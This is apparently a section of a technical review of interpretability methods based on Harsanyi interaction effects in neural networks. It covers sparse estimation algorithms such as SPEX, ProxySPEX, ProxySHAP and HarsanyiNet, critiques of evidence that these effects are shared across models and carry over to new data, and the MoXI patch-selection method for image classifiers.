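When groups are small, group testing can reduce the number of images needed. Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 to test soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. Here, masking any member of a group removes the group's whole effect, so masking many regions at once shows whether at least one of them belongs to the group. For K effects among n regions, if no group has more than t members, the number of images grows only as K·t·log n.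 For 100 effects of up to five regions each on a digit image with 784 regions, this is about 4,800 images instead of 78,400, leaving out constant factors.

The method saves little on small inputs. In an example with six words and four effects, it needs 56 of the 64 possible masked versions. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 100 effects, it recovered every effect from roughly 100,000 masked versions, about 10^−294 percent of those possible.

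Kang and colleagues, a separate team from the one behind the earlier counts, also provide evidence on sparsity. They examined a tree-based model for diagnosing breast cancer and two language models, with about 20 inputs each. A few thousand terms were enough to bring R² close to 1. However, they added terms in order of group size and refitted their values, so the values were not the plain Harsanyi effects. An 18-word review has 4,047 groups of one to four words, so the result mainly shows that an approximation can be accurate without large groups.

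Real effects are unlikely to be scattered at random. Kang and colleagues note that words with a strong pair effect also tend to appear together in important triples. The dog's head has the same nested structure. If the eye and nose are not among the varied regions, their separate effects and their pair effect all fall into one bin. The proof for the noise-resistant version also assumes that all nonzero effects are equally strong, though the researchers expect a minimum strength to be enough in practice. The later SPEX paper, which has the same lead author, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise.

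### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) also uses bins and subtraction, but to find Fourier coefficients. It has to create the bins differently because masking a region doesn't delete the Fourier terms that contain it.

The method draws eight random sets of regions. For each of the 256 possible combinations of these sets, it shows only the regions that belong to an odd number of the sets in the combination. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs produces 256 bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. If the function is sparse, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.

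To find out which group a coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with a fixed set of regions switched between masked and visible. The coefficient changes sign exactly when the group contains an odd number of the switched regions. A series of such switches gives each group its own pattern of plus and minus signs.

Noise can flip some of these signs, so SPEX takes the switched sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. A standard decoder can then recover the group even if a few signs are wrong. Finally, SPEX subtracts the coefficient it has found from the other bins and repeats the process, as in the Sparse Möbius Transform.

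The number of masked inputs is about C·2^b·t·log₂ n, where n is the number of inputs, C the number of independent samplings, b the number of random sets and t the number of errors the code can correct. With the paper's settings (C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5), this is around 25,000 for n = 100 and 38,000 for n = 1,000. All of these runs can happen in parallel.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on language models with film reviews and two question-answering datasets. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. In one question whose background text had 128 sentences, the strongest effect of order three was that of the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary. They caution that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse, and that it may still need too many runs for models that take a lot of computation to run.

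### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by first fitting a simpler model. They masked random sets of inputs, recorded the network's outputs, and trained gradient-boosted trees to predict these outputs from the masks. With images, a decision tree splits the masked images by whether one region is visible, then splits each group by whether another region is visible, and so on. Boosting sums the predictions of many such trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones.

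ProxySPEX computes the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly from the trees' structure, without running the network again. It keeps the largest coefficients and can refit their values to the recorded outputs. In tests on film reviews and on photographs with captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

Trees suit this task because large Fourier coefficients tend to be nested. Butler and colleagues took the strongest coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned photographs, removed one member from each coefficient's group, and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the strongest. This was the case more than 80% of the time.

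This pattern, which they describe as a hierarchy among interactions, can appear even when the Harsanyi effects are not nested. Suppose a network responds only when an eye, a nose and an ear are all visible, with an effect of 8. Its eight Fourier coefficients then all have an absolute value of 1, including those of the pairs and single regions, whose Harsanyi effects are zero. Every AND effect spreads over all subsets of its group in this way, so we should expect nested Fourier coefficients even from a few unrelated AND effects.

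The photograph test used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image and a text match. The inputs were 48 image patches and the words of the caption, 60 to 85 in total. For n inputs, ProxySPEX used between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n masked versions of an example, or roughly 900 to 3,600 when n is 72. It reached the same accuracy as SPEX in about a fifth of the time for CLIP and a third of the time for a small language model. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model without interactions.

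The trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten Fourier terms, each for a random group of five inputs. In such a function, no input makes any difference on average, so there is no good basis for choosing which input to split on.

### ProxySHAP

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced ProxySHAP in May 2026. This method also fits trees to sampled masks, but it is designed to estimate the Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average a group's effect over different surroundings. It computes them directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients.

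Each end point, or leaf, of a tree has a value c, a set R of regions that must be visible to reach it, and a set L of regions that must be masked. On its own, the leaf is a game whose output is c for the images that reach it and 0 for all others. Its Harsanyi effects are on the sets that combine all of R with any subset of L, including the empty one. The effect is c if that subset has an even number of regions and −c if it has an odd number. Adding up the effects of all the leaves gives the effects of the tree.

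Suppose a tree for the dog's head splits first on the nose, then on the eye and then on the ear, and stops as soon as one of them is masked. Its four leaves contain the average outputs of the images that reach them:

| Leaf | Value | Contribution to the effects |
|---|---|---|
| nose masked | 0.4 | +0.4 to the empty set, −0.4 to the nose |
| nose visible, eye masked | 1.15 | +1.15 to the nose, −1.15 to the eye-nose pair |
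| nose and eye visible, ear masked | 2.5 | +2.5 to the eye-nose pair, −2.5 to the triple |
| all visible | 4.0 | +4.0 to the triple |

The tree's effects are 0.4 for the empty set (the true value is 0), 0.75 for the nose (true value 1.0), 1.35 for the pair (1.0) and 1.5 for the triple (1.2). The tree also omits the separate effects of the eye and ear, yet its R² is 0.97.

ProxySHAP can correct such errors. It subtracts the tree's prediction from each sampled output, estimates the interactions in these remainders by a weighted average, and adds them to the tree's interactions. The result is exact when all 2^n images are sampled, but with fewer images the correction adds noise. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled images. For a picture with 60 regions, going from pairs to triples multiplies the bound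 by 60.

The paper therefore recommends the correction only when there are fewer than 30 regions or far more than n^(k−1) images. In the paper's tests, the correction clearly improved pair scores in small games, but it worsened scores for larger groups in some medium-sized games, even with many samples.

Tree depth also limits the order of the effects that can be estimated. A leaf at depth three involves at most three regions, so a sum of such trees has no Harsanyi effects of order four or higher. For very large inputs, the paper suggests 2,000 trees of depth three. This improves the estimates of pair scores, but it also sets the effect of every group of four or more regions to zero, whatever the network computes.

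Across 54 datasets with up to 1,776 features, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few samples, and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that was previously the best with many. The difference was often several orders of magnitude. But 46 of the datasets were tables, and in 24 of these the model under study was a set of boosted trees, which gives a tree-based method like ProxySHAP an advantage. The paper acknowledges this and reports that ProxySHAP also did better on image, language and graph networks.

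The comparison on CLIP is closer to explaining photographs. It used 200 captioned images, two versions of the network, and 60 to 72 patches and words per image-caption pair. The researchers added and removed patches and words in the order given by each explanation's ranking, and measured the gap between the resulting matching-score curves. With 1,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, uncorrected ProxySHAP beat both ProxySPEX and FIxLIP, an earlier regression method made for networks like CLIP. The correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

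### Individual effects or averages

These results are about Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which are easier to estimate from random masks than Harsanyi effects. The reason can be seen in SHAP-IQ, an earlier estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues, which rewrites each interaction score as a weighted sum over all masked images. For Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, every masked image has a nonzero weight in every score, so each run of the network improves all the estimates.

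The Harsanyi effect of a group of k regions depends only on the 2^k images in which everything outside the group is masked. Random sampling almost never produces these images. ProxySHAP draws the number of visible regions first, which makes nearly empty images more common than they would be if a coin toss decided whether to mask each region. Even so, in a picture with 72 regions, the image that shows only one particular pair comes up about once in 187,000 draws. The correction for the tree's errors therefore has almost no data for estimating an individual Harsanyi effect.

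| Method | Main result | Individual Harsanyi effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Möbius transform | All effects | Yes, exactly |
| Sparse Möbius Transform | The nonzero effects | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| SPEX, ProxySPEX | The largest Fourier coefficients | By conversion, for the approximation only |
| ProxySHAP | Shapley and Banzhaf interactions | From the leaves, for the trees only |
| SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ | Averaged interaction scores | No |

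An approximation fitted to half-covered images may be far off on the almost fully covered ones that define small groups' Harsanyi effects. Once a search has found a small group, checking it takes few runs of the network. Running it on eight images gives the exact effect of a triple, and a group of five takes 32. This check would catch an error like the tree's 1.5 for the triple, but it can't find a group that the search missed.

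### HarsanyiNet

All of these methods analyze an existing network. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead built HarsanyiNet, a network whose units directly represent the interactions, so there is no need to search for them.

Training selects which units in earlier layers feed each unit in a HarsanyiNet. A unit is active only if all of its input units are active. Each unit therefore depends on a specific set of input variables, and masking any of them sets the unit to zero, as in an AND effect. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units' activations. The Harsanyi effect of a set is the sum of activation times weight over the units that depend on exactly that set.

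Computing the Shapley values then requires no masking. Running the network once on the intact input gives every unit's activation. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the variables in its set, then adding up each variable's shares, gives the Shapley values. Sampling methods needed thousands of runs to get reasonably close to these values.

Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with two versions of ShapNet, an earlier network designed to produce Shapley values in one run. The shallow version allows interactions among only a few variables. The deep version allows interactions among more variables, but its Shapley values are no longer exact.

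| | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% |
| Shapley error on MNIST | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 | 0.891 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% |
| Shapley error on CIFAR-10 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000002 | 0.409 |

On three tabular datasets, the accuracies were much closer, and the deep ShapNet was slightly more accurate on two. HarsanyiNet's tiny errors come from rounding. For the images, the researchers could check the Shapley values for only 12 randomly chosen variables at a time, with all the others left visible, because computing the exact values for the full image is infeasible. The proof that the values are exact covers all the variables.

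In the image version, each variable is a location in a feature map rather than a pixel. An ordinary convolutional layer computes this map from the picture, and the baseline value of each variable is zero. A location whose features are all zero therefore can't take part in any effect, just as the black nose couldn't when the baseline was black.

The design also limits how many effects the network can have. All channels at one location of a layer share the same set of input variables, so the CIFAR-10 network, with ten blocks of 16×16 locations, can have at most 2,560 groups with nonzero effects. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks have few salient effects. But the sparsity of a HarsanyiNet is built in, so it isn't evidence that other networks are sparse. A HarsanyiNet also can't explain a classifier already in use, because its effects would describe only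 the HarsanyiNet trained to replace that classifier.

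## Whether a large effect shows something the network has learned

A correctly computed effect may not reflect anything the network learned from its training data, since the formula also produces effects from eight rolls of a die. Li and Zhang reasoned that if effects represent learned patterns, they should recur in other images of the same category, push the score in a consistent direction, and appear in other networks trained for the same task. The formula doesn't guarantee any of these properties, so a network's effects could lack each of them. Later studies also examined which effects carry over to new data and when they appear during training.

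### Formulas with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which combinations of regions an image network uses, so Ren, Li and colleagues began with functions whose structure they knew. One of them is

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆

where every variable is 0 or 1. If all six variables equal 1 and masking sets a variable to 0, the correct groups are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}. For a function with m correct groups, the researchers took the m groups with the largest absolute scores. They then divided the number of groups in both lists by the number in at least one of them. A method that finds two of three groups scores 0.5, because the lists share two groups and contain four different ones.

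| Functions | Scores computed on | Harsanyi effect | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | the formulas | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions from Ren, Zhou and colleagues' work on baselines | the formulas | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Hand-made AND-OR functions | a five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
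| Hand-made AND-OR functions | a five-layer network with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect scores on formulas are unsurprising, because the linearity and interaction distribution properties guarantee that, for a sum of products like the one above, the alternating sum returns exactly those products. The two rows for networks are more informative. The researchers trained these networks to imitate the functions, and the largest effects still identified nearly all the right groups. A large effect can therefore reveal a rule that a network has learned, at least when the rule is made of ANDs and the network imitates it closely.

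Some of the competing methods' low scores come from limits the user sets. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor can't score a group of three. In the function above, it gives 1 to {1, 3}, 1 to {4, 6}, and 1/3 to each pair within {3, 4, 5}. Its top three must include one wrong pair, so it scores 0.5 even though it works as intended.

The test also can't show that networks trained on photographs rely on ANDs. Plain Harsanyi effects would do poorly on it if the known rule were an OR, like the one for the ten sky patches.

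Ren, Li and colleagues also measured how closely each method's scores add up to the outputs on masked inputs. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the mean squared error was 55.6 for Shapley values, 2,726 for the Shapley interaction index and about 0.00000000001 for the Harsanyi effects. The last figure is rounding error. Harsanyi effects match any list of outputs exactly, so this comparison is not evidence about the network.

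### Do the same groups recur in other images?

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same effects recur across samples in two networks. For a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses, they marked nine facial parts in each of 50 photographs. For PointNet, they used 100 motorbikes, each divided into nine parts. For each network, they compiled a "dictionary" of the 100 effects that were salient in the most samples. On average, the dictionary contained 83.0% of the salient effects in a face image and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

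Nine parts form 511 nonempty groups, and each group can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so there are 1,022 possible effects. A dictionary of 100 effects chosen at random would cover just under 10% of an image's salient effects, and both results are far above that.

However, a dictionary can easily achieve higher coverage than a random one. Zhang and colleagues describe using the same images to build the dictionary and to measure its coverage. If each of the 50 face images had 30 salient effects drawn at random, some effects would recur by chance, and the 100 most frequent would cover about 25% of each image's list.

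A dictionary of 100 entries also has room for every group of one or two parts. Nine parts form nine single-part groups and 36 pairs, which take up 90 entries if we count AND and OR effects separately. If most of a network's salient effects belonged to these groups, someone could compile a good dictionary without looking at any images. A more demanding test would use new images and compare the dictionary with one that just lists the smallest groups.

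Li and Zhang found similar results in 2023, with dictionaries of 30 to 100 effects that covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones. They counted only effects above 10% of the strongest in the sample, twice their usual threshold.

A group can recur across images but raise the score in some and lower it in others. Li and Zhang therefore measured the share of each group's salient effects in a category that had the more common sign. The average share, weighted toward frequent groups, was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible share is 0.5, but if the signs were random, the expected share would be 0.75 for a group that is salient in two or three images and 0.62 for one that is salient in ten. A share of 0.8 is therefore stronger evidence of a consistent effect when the group is salient in many images.

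The best evidence that recurrence depends on learning comes from Li and Zhang's Wi-Fi networks, whose effects recurred less as the training data became more corrupted. The formula and the number of variables stayed the same, so they can't explain the decline. This comparison would be even more useful for photographs, where many more patterns are possible.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

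Two networks that start from different random parameters are unlikely to develop the same accidental pattern. Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained on the same task, some with the same architecture and some with different ones. Between 50% and 95% of the salient effects in one network were also salient in the other. For random sets of groups of the same sizes, the overlap was usually below 5%.

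The figure for random sets is low because few groups are salient. If 50 of 1,024 groups are salient in the second network, a random group has a 4.9% chance of being among them. The high figures are partly due to unequal thresholds. To reach 95%, Li and Zhang kept only effects above 30% of the strongest in the first network, while an effect in the second network needed to reach 5%. Their result shows that a network's strongest effects are likely to be at least noticeable in another network.

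Agreement is lower when weak effects count too. Ren, Li and colleagues compared all effects of two networks, A and B, by

J = Σ_S min(|I_A(S)|, |I_B(S)|) / Σ_S max(|I_A(S)|, |I_B(S)|)

which is 1 if every group has equally strong effects in both networks. They applied it to pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting parameters. Some pairs had ordinary training, while others had adversarial training, which uses inputs with small changes designed to mislead the network.

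| Architecture and training | TV news | Census | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, ordinary | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Five layers, adversarial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| With skip connections, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| With skip connections, adversarial | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Adversarial training made the networks more alike in every case, so agreement depends on the training method as well as the task. Pairs trained in the ordinary way were far from a full match, even though both networks learned from the same data. The measure, J, does not account for signs, so effects of 3 and −3 count as perfect agreement. It is also sensitive to scale. If every effect in one network is twice as strong as in the other, J is only 0.5, although the pattern is identical.

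In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of language models. They gave two models the same prompt and masked ten of its words in every combination to explain the score of a next token that both models ranked highly. An effect counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Only 2 to 22 effects per prediction were shared, while 58 to 78 were not. The shared effects were stronger on average, involved fewer words and were mostly positive.

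Lou and colleagues also calculated how much of the score came from shared effects. It was between 61% and 77% among the more advanced models they tested, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. Older models such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B had less in common. All the models were small enough to run on every masked prompt, and they did not include larger or closed models.

These percentages compare net totals, which makes the unshared effects look less important than they are. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 3, while two unshared effects are 10 and −9. The unshared effects then have a net total of 1, so the shared effects make up 75% of the score but only 14% of the total absolute strength. Lou and colleagues regard the unshared effects as noise because they cancel so heavily. But effects that cancel on the intact prompt can still matter when some of its words are masked.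 If masking a word removes the effect of −9 but not the effect of 10, the output jumps.

Some of the agreement may also come from how researchers extract the effects. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both follow the method of Chen and colleagues, which favors effects that several models share. The method also makes the models divide the output into AND and OR parts in nearly the same way. On any masked input, each model can depart from the common division by at most half of its average gain.

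Even two fits of the same model can differ widely, so fitting the models separately would hide much of any real agreement between them. But if they are fitted jointly, we can't tell how much they would have agreed otherwise. Repeating the 2026 comparisons with plain Harsanyi effects, which need no fit, would show how much of the agreement remains.

### Which effects carry over to new data

Zhang and colleagues also used agreement between networks to study generalization, which is how well what a network has learned applies to new data. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in half and trained a VGG-16 on each half, using the second half as the test set. They counted an effect in the first network as generalizable if the second network had the same effect with the same sign. If an effect comes from memorizing details of particular photographs,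 a network that never saw those photographs should rarely have it.

More than 70% of the total strength of first-order effects was generalizable, compared with 32.75% for groups of six regions. The share was also higher for positive effects (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%).

Part of the decline with order may occur because overlap by chance depends on the number of possible groups. Ten regions form ten groups of one and 210 groups of six. If each network had eight salient single-region effects, chosen at random, 80% of the first network's would also be salient in the second on average, before comparing signs. If each had ten salient effects among the groups of six, the overlap by chance would be about 5%. Relative to chance, the agreement on groups of six may therefore be stronger than the agreement on single regions.

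Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compared effects within a single network instead. For each category, they averaged each group's effect over the training samples and again over the test samples, then measured how much the two sets of averages overlapped. In networks for handwritten digits and tabular data, the averages matched better for small groups than for large ones.

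This result also needs a comparison, because large groups generally have less stable effects. Their average effects would differ more than those of small groups even between two random halves of the training set. A difference between training and test samples would be a sign of poor generalization only if it were larger than the difference between those halves.

Zhou and colleagues show why the effects of large groups are less stable. Suppose a group's effect is a product with one factor per region, and small changes in the image make each factor vary independently around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a group of k regions, the variance of the product is 1.09^k − 1. The standard deviation is 0.3 for one region, 0.73 for five and 1.17 for ten, which is larger than the mean effect. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of trained networks, the variance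 of the effects grew roughly exponentially with the number of regions in the group. Adversarial changes to the input also reversed the sign of large groups' effects more often than that of small groups' effects.

They tested the connection with memorization more directly by mislabeling up to 30% of the training images. A network can learn an arbitrary label only by memorizing something about the individual image. The effects of large groups grew stronger as the share of wrong labels increased. This is better evidence than the overlap figures because the researchers themselves varied how much the network had to memorize.

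Still, a large group doesn't always indicate memorization. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large ball in an image where every pixel is a region. Recognizing the large ball takes a higher-order effect because it involves more pixels, although both balls are equally simple to a person.

### Why large groups come late in training

In the first of the two training phases mentioned earlier, effects of medium and large groups fade, and in the second, effects of increasingly large groups appear. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports that the second phase begins at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss starts to grow, which is a common sign of overfitting.

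Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on half of Tiny-ImageNet. After eight passes through the data, most of the effects' total strength was in groups of one or two regions, and those effects were already highly generalizable. By 256 passes, the effects of larger groups had grown much stronger.

The theory offered for this pattern treats training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's parameters. It has three steps:

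1. Write the output as a weighted sum of switches, one for each group T. The switch J_T(S) is 1 if all regions of T are visible and 0 otherwise. Its weight w_T is the group's effect.
2. Treat learning as a regression, in which the network adjusts these weights to match the outputs f*(S) of the fully trained network.
3. Add noise to each switch, with a variance that doubles for every additional region. This is the same growth in error that makes high-order effects hard to measure.

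Averaging the squared error over the noise gives the quantity that the weights should minimize:

(1/2^n) Σ_S [ f*(S) − Σ_T w_T J_T(S) ]² + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

The first term rewards a good match with the trained network. The second penalizes strong effects, and the penalty doubles with each additional region in the group. As training proceeds, the noise level σ² falls and the penalty weakens.

The consequences are easiest to see for a single group of k regions when no other group has an effect. All k regions are visible in only one of every 2^k masked images, so a large group matters little for the match while incurring a high penalty. If w* is the effect in the fully trained network, the best weight at noise level σ² is

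w = w* / (1 + 4^k σ²)

The table gives this weight as a percentage of the final effect.

| Regions in the group | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 2% | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 8 | less than 0.1% | 0.2% | 13% |

Single regions reach nearly their full effect while groups of five are still weak, and groups of eight come last. The full theory, which fits all groups together, predicts the same tendency. According to the theory, the best solution at a high noise level replaces random effects from the starting parameters during the first phase.

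The predicted distribution of strength across orders matched the observed one well in networks for images, text and point clouds, though the researchers chose σ² at each point in training to give the best match. The theory also takes the final effects from the trained network rather than predicting them, and assumes that the noise in different switches is independent. It therefore explains why small groups should come before large ones, but doesn't predict when the second phase begins or which groups a network will learn.

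An effect can also be temporary. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on all 1,024 combinations of ten binary variables to output the product of a chosen set of them. The network learned the effect of a small set directly, but when the set was large, effects of small groups appeared first, then effects of larger groups, and the small groups' effects later faded. During this intermediate stage, the effects accurately described the network's current outputs but did not match the rule in the data.

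Overfitting doesn't affect all images equally. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that only some training images, which they call confusing samples, have large groups whose effects mostly cancel out. On the other images, the network still relies mainly on small groups. The confusing samples overlap considerably, but not completely, with the images on which the network has the highest loss.

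Two networks with similar accuracy usually had completely different sets of confusing samples if the parameters in their early layers differed. Later layers and the choice of architecture mattered much less. So even when two networks agree well on average, one may rely on a few small groups to classify a particular photograph while the other has many large effects that cancel out.

### Concepts or summaries of behavior

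Many of these papers describe salient effects as concepts that the network has learned, or as its primitive inference patterns. A weaker claim is that the effects summarize how the output changes as regions appear and disappear. The exact match guarantees the weaker claim, and tests have found that the strongest effects in trained networks often recur in other images and other networks. The stronger claim requires further evidence, and how much depends on what "concept" means.

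Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the effects match human concepts. They write that there is no universally accepted definition of a concept in a neural network, and that their analysis doesn't require such a match. Li and Zhang likewise conclude that it is still hard to call the effects an essential explanation of a network.

The tests of recurrence also rely on people to supply part of the concept. Zhang and colleagues could compare the effect of "left eye and nose" across 50 faces because someone had marked the left eye and nose in each one. On a regular grid, a nose falls into different patches in different photographs, so the same pattern would appear as effects of different groups. A person who has the concept of a nose can recognize one anywhere in a picture, but a Harsanyi effect applies only to a particular set of regions, and the formula provides no way to tell that two sets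 in different images show the same thing.

Ren, Li and colleagues also call the effects causal, which is justified in the sense that masking is an intervention and the effects correctly predict its result on every masked image. They specify that they mean causality between the network's input and output, not causes in the world that the data describe. A large effect for snow and a husky's ears doesn't show whether snow has anything to do with being a husky.

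Zhang and colleagues make a stronger argument for treating the effects as fundamental, which is that they transfer between samples and models in a way that individual neurons do not. But we would expect this difference even if the effects were only summaries. Two networks that classify the same pictures correctly must have similar outputs on them, but their neurons can compute those outputs in many different ways. Other descriptions of the outputs, such as Shapley values, should therefore also agree better than neurons do. Evidence that group effects agree more closely than single-region scores would better support the claim that group effects capture what the networks have in common.

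None of these tests checks for a mechanism inside the network, and the effects measure only how the output responds to masking. To find a mechanism, researchers would have to change activations inside the network and check whether, for example, the joint effect of the eye and nose disappears while the other effects remain.

Researchers outside the Shanghai group have questioned the general practice of explaining a trained network from its outputs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* cites Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations can do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who described failures in health care and called it a false hope to use such explanations for medical decisions. The paper presents it as progress on this problem that Harsanyi effects are sparse and match the network's outputs exactly. But it accepts that a simple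 model can closely match a network's outputs without using the same patterns. That objection also applies to a list of AND and OR effects.

All these test results, like the counts of salient effects, come from studies that Quanshi Zhang coauthored. Replications by other groups, with their own baselines and without a joint fit, would show how much the results depend on the studies' shared methods.

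## Uses on images: decisive regions, photographs and captions

The tests of recurrence used nine or ten regions, few enough to compute every effect. Three applications to whole photographs divide the image into 49 to 784 regions, too many to compute them all. Each application instead computes something that requires less computation: the output of a growing set of patches, the size of marginal contributions, or pair scores from an approximation.

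### Choosing patches one at a time

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, look for a small set of patches that is enough for the network to recognize the class. An image with 196 patches has about 47 trillion sets of eight, so their method, MoXI, builds the set greedily:

1. Show each patch alone and keep the one with the highest output.
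2. Add each remaining patch in turn to those already kept, and keep the best addition.
3. Repeat until the network chooses the correct class.

If S is the set kept so far, the gain from adding patch b has two parts:

f(S∪{b}) − f(S) = [ f({b}) − f(∅) ] + [ f(S∪{b}) − f(S) − f({b}) + f(∅) ]

The first bracket is the patch's own effect, and the second measures how much the kept patches change its contribution. Sumiyasu and colleagues call these the self-context Shapley value and the self-context interaction, because all patches outside S and b stay masked. When S is a single patch, the interaction equals the Harsanyi effect of the pair. For a larger S, it is the sum of the effects of all groups that contain b and at least one patch from S. MoXI therefore uses true Harsanyi effects, but only their totals, which don't show which group inside S is responsible.

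The interaction is useful when patches carry the same information. Suppose an image contains the digits 9, 9, 5 and 2, and the output is the sum of the distinct visible digits. Once one 9 is visible, revealing the other doesn't change the output.

| Patches ranked by | Order | Output after 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect | 9, 9, 5, 2 | 9, 9, 14, 16 |
| Shapley value | 5, 9, 9, 2 | 5, 14, 14, 16 |
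| Greedy choice | 9, 5, 2, 9 | 9, 14, 16, 16 |

Sumiyasu and colleagues trained a network for this task on 2×2 grids of handwritten digits. The greedy order gave higher accuracy than the other two orders when two or three digits were visible. Every test image contained its largest digit twice, which they describe as the most favorable case for using interactions.

Greedy choice does worse when patches raise the output only in combination. If an eye and a nose together add 4 to the output but nothing separately, and each of twenty patches of grass adds 0.1, the method picks all the grass before the eye or the nose. The twenty patches of grass raise the output by only 2, half of what the eye and nose alone would have added.

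MoXI can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the intact image and masking the patch whose removal lowers the output most. The interaction is then measured on the nearly complete image. For two patches, it equals their OR effect with the sign reversed, up to a constant factor. Two interchangeable patches have a negative interaction because masking the second lowers the output much more once the first is masked.

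Ranking all n patches takes at most n(n+1)/2 runs of the network, or 19,306 for 196 patches, whereas computing exact Shapley values would require running it on all 2^196 masked images. The search usually stops early, after a median of six steps (1,161 runs) when adding patches and ten when removing them. On one graphics card, MoXI took an average of 0.60 seconds per image to add patches and 1.34 seconds to remove them. Estimating the Shapley values took 17.9 seconds but gave a score for every patch in the image.

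### Ninety percent accuracy from four percent of the image

The main test used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. A vision transformer can process an incomplete list of patches, so Sumiyasu and colleagues left masked patches out instead of filling them with a baseline value. They compared MoXI with estimated Shapley values and two common kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal features by their gradients, and attention rollout combines the attention weights of a transformer's layers.

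| Method | Accuracy with 4% of the image visible |
|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% |
| Shapley values | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Four percent is about eight patches. In the removal test, hiding 10% of the image reduced accuracy to 16% when MoXI selected the patches and to about 79% when either heat map was used to select them. A second vision transformer and a ResNet-18 gave similar results.

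These gaps are large, but the test favors MoXI. MoXI searches for patches that raise the network's score for the correct class, and the test checks whether those patches make the network choose that class. The heat maps are computed from the intact image and were not designed for this search. MoXI's result shows that a few patches can be enough for the network to choose the correct class, but the network may use others when given the whole photograph. Because MoXI picks the best of nearly 200 candidates at every step, it may also pick patches that happen to raise the score when the image is nearly empty.

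Sumiyasu and colleagues also ran a less circular experiment. They kept the removal order but, instead of hiding the patches, damaged them with noise, fog and other common corruptions, which MoXI's search had never used. MoXI's patches again caused the sharpest early fall in accuracy, except under adversarial noise, where attention rollout did slightly better.

Searching by adding patches and searching by removing them can highlight different parts of the same photograph. For a duck on water, adding patches selected both the duck and the sea, while removing patches selected only the duck. This makes sense if the sea helps when only a few patches of the duck are visible but isn't needed when the whole duck is. The choice between the two searches therefore depends on whether the user wants to know which patches are enough for the classification or which ones it needs.

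The stopping rule can also be misleading because the correct class may rank first while its probability is still very low, and adding another patch can then change the answer. The published code lets the user set a minimum probability to avoid this.

MoXI's results were more mixed in a later comparison by Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026). *H-Sets* tested MoXI with ROAD, which replaces important pixels with noisy interpolated values and measures the loss of accuracy. MoXI scored higher than Integrated Gradients, a standard method for scoring single pixels, on three of four networks with ImageNet photographs, but on only one of four with bird photographs. Mehrotra and colleagues also found MoXI's maps too localized, often marking one small region and missing its surroundings.

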